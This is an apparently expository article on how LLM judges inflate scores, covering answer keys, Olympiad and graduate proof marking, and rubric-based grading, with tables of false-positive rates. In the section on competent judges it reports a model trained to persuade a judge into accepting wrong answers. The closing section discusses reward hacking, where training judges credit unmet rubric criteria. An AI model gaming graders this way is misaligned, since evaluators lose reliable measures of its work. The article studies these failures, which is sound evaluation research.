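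The guessing model of Thakur and colleagues helps to separate a judge's ignorance from its leniency. The error rates without the key imply that Opus had to guess on 42% of the answers and guessed "correct" 27% of the time. Qwen3-14B had to guess on 87% and guessed "correct" 53% of the time, while Qwen3-8B had to guess on 80% and guessed "correct" 72% of the time. Qwen3-14B barely favoured acceptance when it guessed, but it still more than doubled the score, because four out of five answers were wrong and it accepted almost half of them. On a hard test, even a judge that guesses at random can inflate scores. Opus also had to guess on many answers, but it usually guessed "incorrect", and it inflated the score by under 3 points.

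Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers, so the two Qwen judges may also have been lenient because the answers came from their own model family. They were most lenient with answers written without any sources, of which only 4.2% were correct. Qwen3-14B accepted 68% of the wrong ones and Qwen3-8B accepted 91%, and both ranked this method first out of six. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may find less to object to in an answer that presents no evidence.

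Showing the judge relevant material did not replace the answer key well. With up to eight passages from the literature, Opus still accepted 8.9% of wrong answers, down from 11.1%, since a few passages cannot establish a median over hundreds of papers. The passages helped the Qwen judges more, but both still accepted at least a quarter of the wrong answers. Opus had particular trouble with answers that came from database queries, accepting 46.6% of the wrong ones with no help, 26.0% when it could read the queries and their results, and 0.8% with the key.

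Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, also report that judges without a reference answer were too generous, in three languages. In some settings, adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and the new verdicts generally agreed with those of human annotators.

### Accepting wrong answers to problems a judge can solve

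A fluent answer can mislead even a competent judge, so lack of knowledge cannot fully explain why judges accept wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this using Qwen3-4B as the judge, which solved 93% of a set of grade-school maths problems on its own. The wrong answers were unusually persuasive because they came from a model Zhou had trained to win the judge's approval. The judge accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The wrong answer was in its prompt both times.

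A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its FPR cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The actual FPR was ten times as high, which means the judge took its "own" solution largely from the answer it was grading instead of recomputing it. This was already happening before the persuasive training, when Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

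GPT-4 had the same weakness in 2023. In the maths test by Zheng and colleagues, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. That number fell to 6 when it had to reason step by step first and to 3 when it had a reference answer. GPT-4 had written the references itself, so most of the improvement did not require outside knowledge. Twenty trials are very few, but much newer models still have the problem. In the test that Blanco describes, the developer took Gemini 3.8 Flash's correct answer to a counting problem and changed the result from 502 to 503 throughout. Gemini, which had solved all 90 problems, passed the altered answer with 100% confidence. GLM-5 noticed that the sum in the text still came to 502.

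Writing its own answer first helps a judge only if that answer is usually right. Zhou also had judges choose among 16 candidate programs for each coding problem. Solving the problem first cut an 8B judge's inflation from 38 to 23 points, but it raised inflation from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4o used its own solution as a reference to pick the correct one of two answers. Its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it could not.

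A judge can therefore wrongly accept an answer in two ways, and a correct key helps with both. It gives an ignorant judge the knowledge it lacks, and it gives a competent judge something to rely on besides the answer it is grading. Without a key, judges seem to be generous by default. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges working without a reference gave ratings that bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most answers look good when read alone.

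### Twenty-four exam questions

If a judge with an answer key only has to compare answers against it, a cheap judge should do almost as well as an expensive one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tests this. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the published papers of three Taiwanese national exams once and extracted the questions and their rubrics. Each rubric contains the official answer and, where the examiners publish them, criteria with defined levels. The test used 24 open-ended questions from 2024 to 2026, in subjects from chemistry to civics.

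Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before replying. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers as a check. Six configurations of two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, graded everything once. Including two follow-up experiments, the judges gave 5,760 verdicts.

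With the full rubric, the choice among the six cheap judge configurations hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. The rest came mainly from particular judges disagreeing about particular answers. When Luna answered with more effort, its score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but the same change in a judge's effort moved the average mark it gave by at most 0.006. The frontier judges gave much the same marks as the cheap ones.

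The follow-up experiments removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric. When judges had the official answer but not the criteria, reliability was 0.888 and scores rose by only 0.016 of full marks. When they had neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074. Effort also began to matter in that case, with Luna's marks differing from the full-rubric consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

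Answers to the 24 questions averaged about 0.87 of full marks. If the twelve were similar, a judge that gave everything full marks would have added only about 0.13, so a rise of 0.074 is more than half the largest rise possible.

The results for individual questions fit the explanation that judges need the key less when they can solve the question themselves. Judges could work out the answers to one maths question and one civics question, and on these they separated good answers from bad as clearly without the key as with it. On questions they could only check against the key, removing it cut the spread in scores between the six sets of answers to about a third of its size.

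No human marked these answers, so the experiment shows that cheap judges agree with expensive ones, but not that either is right. Most of the answers were good, so the judges had few chances to accept a wrong one. Three of the twelve follow-up questions were essays with no official answer. Removing their criteria left the judges with nothing to mark against, yet the essays still got nearly identical marks. The finding that criteria are redundant therefore comes from the other nine questions.

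Luna and Sonnet 5 are also far from the weakest judges in use. In the solar-cell study, which had independently computed answers, Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of the wrong answers even with the answer key, and reported a score 12 points too high. Laddha and colleagues found that 60–65% of the errors their three best small judges made were wrong acceptances, although those judges also had the correct answer. A key lowers how capable a judge needs to be, but the judge still needs some skill to compare a paragraph of prose with a number and a tolerance rule.

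### When a key or a rubric misleads

Wrong answer keys mislead strong judges too. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, by having them mark physics answers with a deliberately false solution in the prompt. All five marked less accurately than they had with no solution, and they sometimes gave almost no marks to correct work because it differed from the false solution. Krumdick and colleagues found that wrong references lowered the false positive rate and raised the false negative rate, so this kind of error deflates scores. They also checked GPT-4's references for the 40 maths and reasoning questions and found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of them.

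A correct key can also be too narrow. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its TPR and TNR, from 0.645 to 0.919 on a task where a correct answer largely repeats the reference. But when the judge had to find errors in summaries, which can be good in many ways, the reference caused it to mark more correct sentences as wrong. This effect was small and statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that using several judges won't help, because they all share the error.

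Written criteria seem to affect the direction of errors more than their number. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the long prompt that reduced leniency also lowered the judges' accuracy slightly, from 96.6% to 96.0%. The published shares imply that wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to 249 while wrong rejections rose from about 76 to 226, a shift that accuracy alone doesn't show.

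Criteria can also cause leniency if a judge reads them too literally. Suppose the rule is to fail any answer that makes a false claim about aspirin, and an answer discusses only ibuprofen. A judge that applies the rule literally passes the answer, even if it notices that the answer is useless. A judge that goes by the rule's intent fails it, but might overcount failures by also failing answers the evaluator meant to allow. Rewriting the rule fixes this case, but no list of rules will cover every such answer.

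Weaker judges can apply even clear instructions loosely. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), which tests models on Greek exams, describes a question about which word in an ancient text a pronoun refers to. The answer named the wrong thing altogether. The judge, Gemma-3-27B, had the right word in its prompt but gave partial credit for the effort to explain the wider context.

### When a cheap judge is enough

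A cheap judge is good enough if someone has checked its answer key, the key covers every acceptable answer, and the judge accepts few enough wrong answers. The third condition depends on how hard the test is, because wrong acceptances raise the score by the share of answers that are wrong (1 − *s*) times the judge's false positive rate (FPR). If four in five answers are wrong, the judge can accept at most 2.5% of them to keep the score from being more than 2 points too high. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 easily met that limit when given the key, but Qwen3-14B did not, as it still accepted 10.3% of wrong answers. If only one answer in ten is wrong, even an FPR of 17% adds less than 2 points. Long proofs need more caution because a marking scheme can mislead a small judge.

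Without an answer key, a judge should be able to solve most of the problems itself, and it should write down its own answer before considering the one it is grading. The evaluator has to measure that ability on the actual questions and count unfinished attempts as failures. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 84% on the questions it finished but 63% on all questions. A judge that solves the problem first will also reject correct answers whenever its own answer is wrong, so the scores it gives can be too low.

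If the judge fails this test, it is usually better to spend money on the answer key than on a stronger judge. A strong model can write the reference answers once, and people can check them before a cheap judge uses them thousands of times. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues found that their five judges had an average kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with answers written by human experts.

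## Marking mathematical proofs: the hardest test of leniency

A mathematical proof is hard to mark because each step relies on the ones before it. A false claim on the first page can invalidate the next three pages, however sound they look on their own, so a marker has to follow the whole argument. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share little text, which limits what a judge can learn by comparing a proof with a reference solution. Computers can check proofs written in a formal language, but mathematicians still write most of theirs in prose.

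Proofs are also a good test because experts have marked a lot of them. For Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 people who had competed at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad judged 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two of them judged about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each expert errs with probability *p*, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

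0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

which puts *p* at about 5%. GPT-5 matched the experts' verdicts 90.8% of the time. A strong judge in 2025 could therefore tell a correct Olympiad proof from an incorrect one about as well as a second expert could. Weaker judges do much worse, and even strong ones can be generous when they have to decide how much credit a flawed proof deserves.

### Scores 22 times too high

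In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), each worth 7 points. Every model tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2.0 or less. Three AI judges then marked the same solutions, each prompted with the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked answer.

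| Solutions by | Experts | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 |

Petrov and colleagues report that judges inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. That figure comes from o3-mini grading its own solutions, which it gave 19.5 points and the experts gave 0.9. The ratio is so large mainly because the experts' score is close to zero. If o3-mini had added the same 18.6 points to DeepSeek-R1's score of 12.6, the ratio would have been only 2.5. Its largest error in points was on QwQ, whose score it raised by 22.6. On average, o3-mini added 14.1 points, Claude 3.7 added 12.9 and o4-mini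 added 4.8.

These errors also made the ranking wrong. The experts ranked DeepSeek-R1 first and QwQ near the bottom, while o3-mini ranked QwQ first and DeepSeek-R1 below its own solutions. Subtracting a constant from every score would not have corrected this.

Of the three judges, those better at solving the problems marked more strictly. The experts gave o4-mini's solutions 8.0 points, Claude 3.7's 1.5 and o3-mini's 0.9. But three judges are too few to establish a pattern, and o4-mini was not impartial, since almost two-thirds of the points it added went to the four models from OpenAI, its own maker.

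### Why a high correlation does not rule out inflation

Leniency is worst on poor proofs. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark two sets of Olympiad solutions from 0 to 7, with a short description of each mark but no reference solution. It gave too much credit mostly to solutions that deserved between 0 and 4 points, and was much more accurate on those that deserved 5 or more. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that a judge has difficulty scoring an unfinished attempt when it can't complete that approach, even if it could solve the problem another way.

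On the larger set, Gemini's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts' marks but were off by 2.3 points on average. Giving every solution the experts' mean mark would have produced a smaller average error of 1.9 points.

Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, and it ignores any constant that a judge adds. It also ignores stretching and squeezing of the scale. Suppose a judge gives

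mark = 4 + (3/7) × true mark

A judge can give worthless proofs 4 points and perfect ones 7 and still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true marks. If a generator's proofs deserve 1 point on average, this judge gives them an average of 4.4.

Real judges can come close to this. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 200 AI-generated solutions with deliberate errors. With reasoning on, its marks correlated at 0.77 with the intended marks and were 0.1 points too high on average. With reasoning off, the correlation fell only slightly, to 0.73, but the marks were 2 points too high on average. The two settings would look nearly interchangeable from the correlations alone.

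The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's ProofAutoGrader, which Luong, Hwang and colleagues describe in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). It is Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' across 170 internal models. This is good evidence that it can rank models, which is useful to a laboratory comparing versions of its own system, but not that a model with a score of 60% has earned 60% of the marks. Each model's score is also an average over many proofs, so errors on single proofs partly cancel before the correlation is calculated. Luong and colleagues seem aware of these limits, since they call the grader a reasonable proxy and base all their main results on human marks.

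### Lenient in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

Olympiad problems need ingenuity but little advanced theory. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on proofs from late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models attempted 272 problems in ten fields, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the results as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof passes at 0.9 or above, which allows a small omission but not a logical error. Seven AI judges then marked the same proofs, using a rubric for each problem that AI models had drafted and the experts had revised.

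The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 72.2%. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts, but it did so partly by making errors in both directions. It accepted 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed. In the formula from the first section, this gives

0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722

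Its wrong acceptances added 12.8 points to the pass rate, and its wrong rejections removed 8.3. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the failed proofs, and Maverick accepted 74.8%.

Such error rates inflate pass rates more when the generator is weak. The experts passed only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. If the judges' overall error rates held for these proofs, DeepSeek-V3 would pass 53% of them and Maverick 81%.

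The judges also marked every proof with a second, stricter rubric that penalises the use of advanced theorems without derivation. For this rubric, Gonzalez and colleagues give both error rates for all seven judges, from which the pass rates follow:

| Judge | Failed proofs accepted (FPR) | Passed proofs rejected (FNR) | Pass rate (experts: 68%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% | 71% |
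| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% | 89% |

Under the stricter rubric, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate looks perfect, although the judge still accepted more than a third of the failed proofs. The experts used only the first rubric, so some of the apparent wrong rejections may be correct applications of the stricter rule. Five judges have false positive rates within about 7 points of one another, while the other two are far more lenient. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern among judges of computer-using agents. The stricter wording had little effect on any judge with rates for both rubrics, and Maverick's false positive rate fell by less than 3 points.

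The paper's summary gives a mean inflation of up to +0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, +0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, +0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and +0.36 for Maverick, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each figure is for the field where that judge inflated marks most, which for Qwen and Maverick was combinatorics, so it overstates the judge's overall inflation. Over all fields, the experts' average mark was 0.795 and Maverick's was 0.901, an inflation of about 0.11. GPT-5.2 Pro's overall inflation was about 0.04.

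In some fields the judges were harsher than the experts. Grok 4 marked complex analysis 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3 marked it 0.14 too low. In algorithms, Grok 4 was 0.07 too low and Gemini 3 Pro was 0.05 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think that experts accept proofs that skip routine steps a specialist could easily fill in, while the judges mark them down. The complex analysis sample may be small, since a check for leaked solutions that covered 214 of the 272 problems included only six from this field.

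The mix of right and wrong proofs probably explains part of the contrast. The generators often failed in combinatorics, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only 9.1% of the problems, so the judges had many flawed proofs to overmark. In differential equations, two of the generators passed every problem, which left almost no room to overmark their proofs.

### Credit for an error message

Some of the judges' marks in QEDBench are hard to explain as a difference in standards. When a generator timed out, its answer sometimes consisted of the restated problem and an error message. The experts gave these answers 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave one 0.5 and another 0.25, even though it stated in its explanations that neither contained a proof. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Most of the judges gave 0.9 to supposed proofs that relied on invented algebraic facts, while the experts gave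 them 0 or 0.25.

Judges also marked down a correct objection. One problem about minimum spanning trees, the networks of lowest total weight that connect a set of points, required a proof of a supposed equivalence that holds in only one direction. A solution showed this with a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 judged the mathematics correct but cut the mark to 0.75 because the task was to prove the statement.

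The test may have put the judges at a disadvantage, since they had to give a score before explaining it. A judge that writes out its analysis before scoring might notice more errors. But Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs with written critiques and found that judges often identified a serious flaw and still gave a generous mark. If so, better error detection alone will not remove the leniency, because the judge also has to lower the mark enough to reflect the errors it finds.

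Experts also make mistakes in marking. A problem on Venn diagrams asked for a construction that is known to be impossible in general. One expert wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution was wrong for this reason but gave it 0.75, a mark meant for a nearly accurate proof. Mistakes like this add noise to the comparison, but they would have to be very common to explain Maverick's 90.2%.

### Marking with and without the scheme

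The judges in *Proof or Bluff?* were lenient even though they had a marking scheme. To test whether the scheme helped, Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors in them to produce 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. The most common errors were logical gaps and theorems applied where their conditions did not hold. Two experts marked each solution. Their marks were within one point of each other 85% of the time, and neither was noticeably more generous.

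The study covers 20 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. All 20 marked the solutions with the marking scheme and a reference solution in the prompt, and 14 also marked them given only the problem and the solution to be marked. The table gives the average error in points out of 7, where a plus sign means the judge was too generous.

| Judge | With scheme | Without scheme |
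|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | +2.1 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
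| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | −0.6 | −1.4 |

When given the marking scheme, 18 of the 20 models were too generous. GPT-4o's bias of +3.1 is about what a judge would have if it gave every solution full marks.

Smaller models were usually more lenient, but size did not reliably predict leniency. Among the Qwen models, the error was +2.9 at 8B parameters, +2.0 for the newer 9B version and +1.9 at 27B. GPT-5-mini was more lenient than GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model, was less lenient than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which overmarked by more than a point. Turning on reasoning mattered more than most differences in size. It cut DeepSeek-V3.2's error from +2.1 to +0.3 and made DeepSeek-V4-Flash slightly harsh instead of lenient, but it had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

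Without the scheme, 13 of the 14 judges gave lower marks, and 11 ended up below the experts. The lower marks were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was 3 points off on a typical solution, and its marks had almost no relation to the experts'. Harshness without a scheme seems to depend on the material. On the 200 AI-generated solutions, most judges stayed generous without the scheme, but seven of the eight judges tested both ways still gave higher marks with it.

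### How a scheme can make a judge match keywords

The scheme made some judges' marks less accurate as well as higher. Without it, the typical error fell from 3.1 points to 2.4 for Qwen3-8B, from 1.9 to 1.8 for GPT-5-mini, and from 2.2 to 1.9 for Kimi-K2.5. The published averages also show a drop for Qwen3.5-27B, from 2.3 to 1.7.

Ospanov and colleagues explain this with examples. In a problem about sharing cupcakes, one solution sets up the wrong graph in its first step, and the rest of the argument depends on that graph. The experts gave it 0, and GPT-5-mini, without the scheme, marked the first step as fatal and gave an average of 0.75 over 16 attempts. With the scheme, it still withheld the points for the graph but gave partial credit for the later use of Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching people to objects, and the average rose to 5.62. On another problem, GPT-5-mini flagged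 an inequality as lacking a clear derivation when it had no scheme, but with the scheme it accepted the same inequality as "clear and valid" and gave full marks to a solution worth 1 point.

A marking scheme splits one judgement into several small ones. The judge checks whether the proof contains, for example, a graph, an application of Hall's theorem and a reduction to a smaller case, rather than whether the proof works. A wrong proof can mention all three. The scheme also lists the points for each item, and a judge that starts from the maximum may deduct too little.

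The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but has gaps. The six worked examples are the ones with the largest differences between the two conditions. The prompts with a scheme also included a reference solution, so either could have caused the extra credit. Because the researchers made the flawed solutions by editing correct ones, the flawed solutions may resemble the scheme more closely than ordinary wrong proofs would.

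Ospanov and colleagues' own results contradict their further claim that larger models don't have the problem. Kimi-K2.5, one of their three examples of a "small" judge, has about a trillion parameters. On another wrong cupcake proof, Gemini 3 Pro behaved like GPT-5-mini. It deducted points for the faulty definition but gave full credit for the steps that depended on it, and usually gave 6 points where the experts gave 0. A judge's ability to account for an early error in the rest of its marking seems to matter more than its size.

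### Two ways to make the marks stricter

Asking the same judge repeatedly did not help. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts all agreed on most of the solutions, so a majority vote was as generous as a single attempt. Ospanov and colleagues instead built MABGrader, which has the model write the best possible defence of each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a defence is, over 16 rounds. It first rates each defence once, and from then on each round returns to the mark with the highest value of

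average rating + *c* × √(2 ln *t* / *N*)

where *t* is the number of the round, *N* is how often the model has already rated that mark's defence, and *c* is a constant. The second term is larger for marks with few ratings, so the method keeps checking promising marks that it has examined less.

This cut Gemini 3 Pro's average error from +1.4 to +0.3 and Kimi-K2.5's from about +2.2 to +0.2. Defending a mark of 0 forces the model to argue that the early error invalidates everything after it. But part of the strictness comes from a rule that picks the lowest mark when several tie. In one example, the model rated the defences of 5 and 7 equally fair, and the rule picked 5, which matched the experts' mark. The method can also overcorrect, as it did with Qwen3.5-27B, which went from 1.8 points too generous to 1.0 too harsh.

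Training can also make a small judge much stricter. Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning overmarked by 3.2 points when it had the marking scheme, and training on AI-generated flawed solutions reduced this to 0.3. The bias stayed small when the training data left out the USAMO 2025 problems. But the model was still a poor marker, as its agreement rose from 0.02 to only 0.35, compared with 0.76 between the two experts. Dekoninck and colleagues had more success with the simpler task of judging proofs as correct or incorrect. After training on expert verdicts, their 8B model was right 88.1% of the time, close to GPT-5.

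### Why answer keys still work for short answers

Answer keys worked well on exam questions, where cheap judges with a rubric gave much the same marks as frontier models, but a key seems to settle less when the answer is a proof. Luong and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare short final answers to Olympiad-level problems with the correct ones, and it accepted only 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 correct ones. Yet the same model overmarked the flawed USAMO proofs by more than a point out of 7, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme.

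To mark a short answer, the judge only has to compare it with the key. If the key gives 502 and the answer is 503, the judge needs no further mathematics. A marking scheme for a proof lists the steps that a good proof takes, but the mark depends on whether each step follows from the last. No scheme can list every way a step can fail to follow, so the judge still has to do this difficult checking itself. The exam answers were also mostly good, whereas nearly all of the 48 USAMO solutions contained a planted error.

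A judge of proofs should therefore look for errors in the whole argument before it awards points for the parts. The five-step procedure of Mahdavi and colleagues comes close to this. It finds the reference solution most similar to the proof, divides that solution into its main ideas and builds a rubric from them. It then looks for errors and contradictions before deciding the mark. The procedure agreed better with the experts than a single pass without references did, though the references may explain as much of the improvement as the order of the steps.

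An evaluator who only needs a pass rate can skip partial credit. This should help with Olympiad attempts that are plainly incomplete, where Gemini gave most of its excess points. It will help less with proofs that fail because of one subtle gap. When Gonzalez and colleagues asked their judges for a strict pass or fail, the lenient judges still passed many proofs that the experts had failed.

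## False positives on rubric criteria and the training gains they produce

Rubrics for open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, can be much longer than a marking scheme for a proof. Those in the RubricHub collection have about 30 criteria each. The judge gives a verdict on every criterion, so even a slight tendency to credit missing content adds up. Developers also use rubric scores to train models, and errors then do more damage because the model learns to write the kinds of answers that the judge overrates.

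### How criterion verdicts add up to a score

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, combine the verdicts like this:

score = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

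The formula ignores the minus signs of negative weights, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for basing the paracetamol dose on the child's weight, 3 for explaining when to seek urgent care, and −2 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that gets the dose right but leaves out urgent care and recommends aspirin deserves 5 points out of 10, or 0.5. A judge that wrongly credits it with the urgent care advice gives it 0.8, and a judge that also overlooks the aspirin gives it 1.0.

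A lenient judge therefore errs by answering "yes" to positive criteria and "no" to negative ones. A judge that answers "yes" to everything would give this answer 0.8, because it would credit the answer with the missing advice but also report the aspirin. If weak models tend to mark whatever they are asked about as present, as Sachdeva and Boudol's results on hateful comments suggest, negative criteria could offset some of the inflation in their scores.

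The size of an error also depends on the denominator. HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, subtracts points for faults but divides by the sum of the positive weights only. On that scale, the correct score for the answer is 3/8, or 0.375, and the two lenient judges would give it 0.75 and 1.0.

### Seven judges against a frontier panel

Mahmoud and colleagues had seven models judge answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the answers. They compared the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

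| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly refused | Medical: net | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused | Science: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | +1.4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | +1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | +1.6 | 5.5% | 2.4% | +3.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 1.4% | +6.3 | 8.4% | 1.2% | +7.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | +0.5 | 5.7% | 3.5% | +2.2 |
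| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 2.9% | +4.8 | 13.0% | 2.2% | +10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | +3.5 | 19.8% | 4.4% | +15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | +36.1 | 31.0% | 1.5% | +29.5 |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts, whereas the false positive rates (FPRs) in earlier sections are shares of wrong answers only. If every criterion has the same positive weight, the percentage of verdicts that wrongly give credit minus the percentage that wrongly refuse it equals the score inflation in percentage points.

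On a separate set of medical questions, the panel credited the same model's answers with about 29% of the available weight. If the answers here met a similar share of the criteria, a rough estimate is that GPT-4o-mini credited 15% of the unmet criteria and failed to credit 23% of the met ones, while Qwen3-30B-A3B credited over half of the unmet criteria. GPT-4o-mini still inflated the score because there were more than twice as many unmet criteria as met ones.

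The judges at the top and bottom of the table fit the suspicion that weaker judges are more lenient, but those in the middle fit it less well. On medical questions, GPT-5-mini agreed with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B, yet it would have inflated the score by 6.3 points, compared with only 0.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-4o-mini gave more undeserved credit than GPT-5-nano but also withheld more deserved credit, so its medical score would have been closer to the panel's. On science questions it withheld less deserved credit and inflated the score by over 15 points.

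Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, because the panel members differ from each other by more than that. On medical questions, Gemini 3 Pro was 2.9 points more generous than the majority of the other two, and GPT-5.4 was 2.5 points stricter. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criterion verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores confirm that GPT-4o-mini is weaker than GPT-OSS-120B, but they don't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B.

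A consistent judge can still be lenient. *Rubricon* (2026) tested four judges against human experts on over 3,400 criterion verdicts. GPT-5-mini did best, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs. But in the table above, the same model wrongly gave credit over five times as often as it wrongly refused it on medical questions, and a judge this consistent will also repeat its lenient verdicts.

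### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from training in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and all three panel members marked it as not met. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size, shown here with invented examples.

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
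|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion met | 36.0% | Tells the patient to take the tablet with food and avoid alcohol | Mentions food but not alcohol |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | States that the rash is not contagious | Says only that the child can go to school |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | States that the vaccine protects for about ten years | Explains that protection fades and boosters exist |

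The most common error within these groups was overlooking one of two required elements, at 32.9% of all cases. The judges' prompt already told them to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so a clearer instruction may not help much. Evaluators could split such criteria in two so that the judge has to give a verdict on each part. Splitting would not stop a judge from inferring a statement from context or accepting a related statement in place of the required one.

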